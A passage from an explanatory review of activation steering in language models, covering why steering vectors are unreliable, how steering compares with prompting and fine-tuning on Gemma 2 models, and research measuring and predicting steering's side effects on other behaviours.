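$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot s = s \cdot s = \|s\|^2,$$

which is positive unless $s$ is exactly zero. If three questions have differences of 3, 2 and −1 along a line, $s$ is 4/3 and the effects are 4, 2.7 and −1.3. The average is 1.8, although one question in three moves the wrong way. A positive average on these questions is therefore guaranteed, however much they disagree. On new questions it isn't guaranteed, but it still says little about how many of them the vector helps.

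A fooling rate avoids this problem because it counts inputs instead of averaging the size of the effect. The share of questions that shift the wrong way is also based on a count, but it treats tiny shifts like large ones, and some of them may be too small to change the model's answer.

Steering can also fail because some inputs don't need it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that researchers usually compute vectors to turn examples without a behaviour into examples with it, then apply them to every input. When the model would already have shown the behaviour, steering can make that behaviour less likely.

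Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences $d_i$ pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along $s$. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and the differences could also be scattered because the questions don't all measure the same behaviour. Also, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and imitations of public figures, and found that measures of separation did not predict success. It also found that increasing the steering strength makes a trait stronger up to a point, then weaker.

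Even a reliable steering vector may not be the only one that works, because, as with refusal, quite different directions can have similar effects. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A simpler way to change a model's behaviour is to ask it to behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two small Gemma 2 models express a given concept while answering ordinary requests. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and how relevant they were to the request. The table shows how much five of the methods changed these scores in the smaller model, for requests in English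 and in four other languages.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Steering, A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Steering, HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

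The difference of averages, the usual way to compute a refusal direction, did worst. In English, it reduced relevance nearly as much as it increased expression of the concept. A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting but also did more damage. When Yang and colleagues averaged 11 kinds of side effect, including losses of knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency, no steering method in either model beat prompting on the concept without doing more harm. This result partly depends on weighting all 11 equally, and larger models might behave differently.

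*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly reports that prompting is stronger and more stable than steering overall. Steering's performance depended heavily on how specific the target was, and it matched or beat prompting only when the target was broad.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) studied how prompts change a model's activations and trained steering methods to imitate those changes. One of these methods, A-PSR, uses learned directions but varies the strength for each token according to the activations. Choi and Farnia likewise keep their universal directions fixed and adapt the size of the perturbation to each input. In both cases, the useful direction seems to vary less across inputs than the distance to move along it.

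### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured what else steering changes in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered each of three language models along directions for about 50 behaviours and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. They used five steering strengths, fitted a line to the scores, and recorded the total change over the range of strengths that left the text intact.

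Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so arbitrary disturbances to the activations don't explain the side effects.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects, in which steering made answers either more concise or longer, more detailed and more proactive. Response length alone explained at most 19% of the measured effects. The whole table of effects had only 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling.

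That count depends on the formula. The participation ratio is usually one divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance. With one share at 64%, it can't exceed 1/0.64², or about 2.4, so Ong and colleagues presumably used another form or adjusted the table first. Either way, the figure describes which behaviours change together, not how many directions the model uses internally.

The side effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. In 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. The cosine between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry. The best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects, and a low cosine with the refusal direction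 was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

Side effects also depend on how one computes the direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two methods of reducing one kind of false statement in Llama 3.1 8B. One method also reduced a second kind, while the other increased it. Steering only when a condition is met often reduced side effects while keeping most of the intended effect.

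### Why shared directions are still useful

Despite these problems, shared directions are unusually easy to find and test. Khrulkov and Oseledets computed an effective universal perturbation from only 16 photographs. Yang and colleagues found that the difference of averages kept a relatively large part of its full effect with only a few examples, although that effect was small. Using more examples makes the direction more consistent. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, vectors computed from 5 to 30 questions varied widely, while vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 questions had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another.

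A researcher can then add the direction, compare the result with the effect of adding a random direction, and count how many inputs move each way. This makes the explanation easier to prove wrong than most other explanations of a model's behaviour. The researcher can also check how closely the differences $d_i$ agree before steering the model. This check takes little compute, and weak agreement can warn that a vector may fail.

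Some side effects are predictable too. Ong and colleagues used 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers to learn two things: how activations at the layer they steer relate to those a few layers later, and which later activations go with each behaviour. If $v_i$ is the steering direction for behaviour $i$, $W$ is the learned map between the layers and $r_j$ is the direction that detects behaviour $j$, the predicted side effect is

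$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

Because $v_i$ and $r_j$ play different roles, the prediction can change when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at predicting which side effects would be largest. How easily each behaviour changes under steering in general was a better predictor of that, but it requires measurements from steered models.
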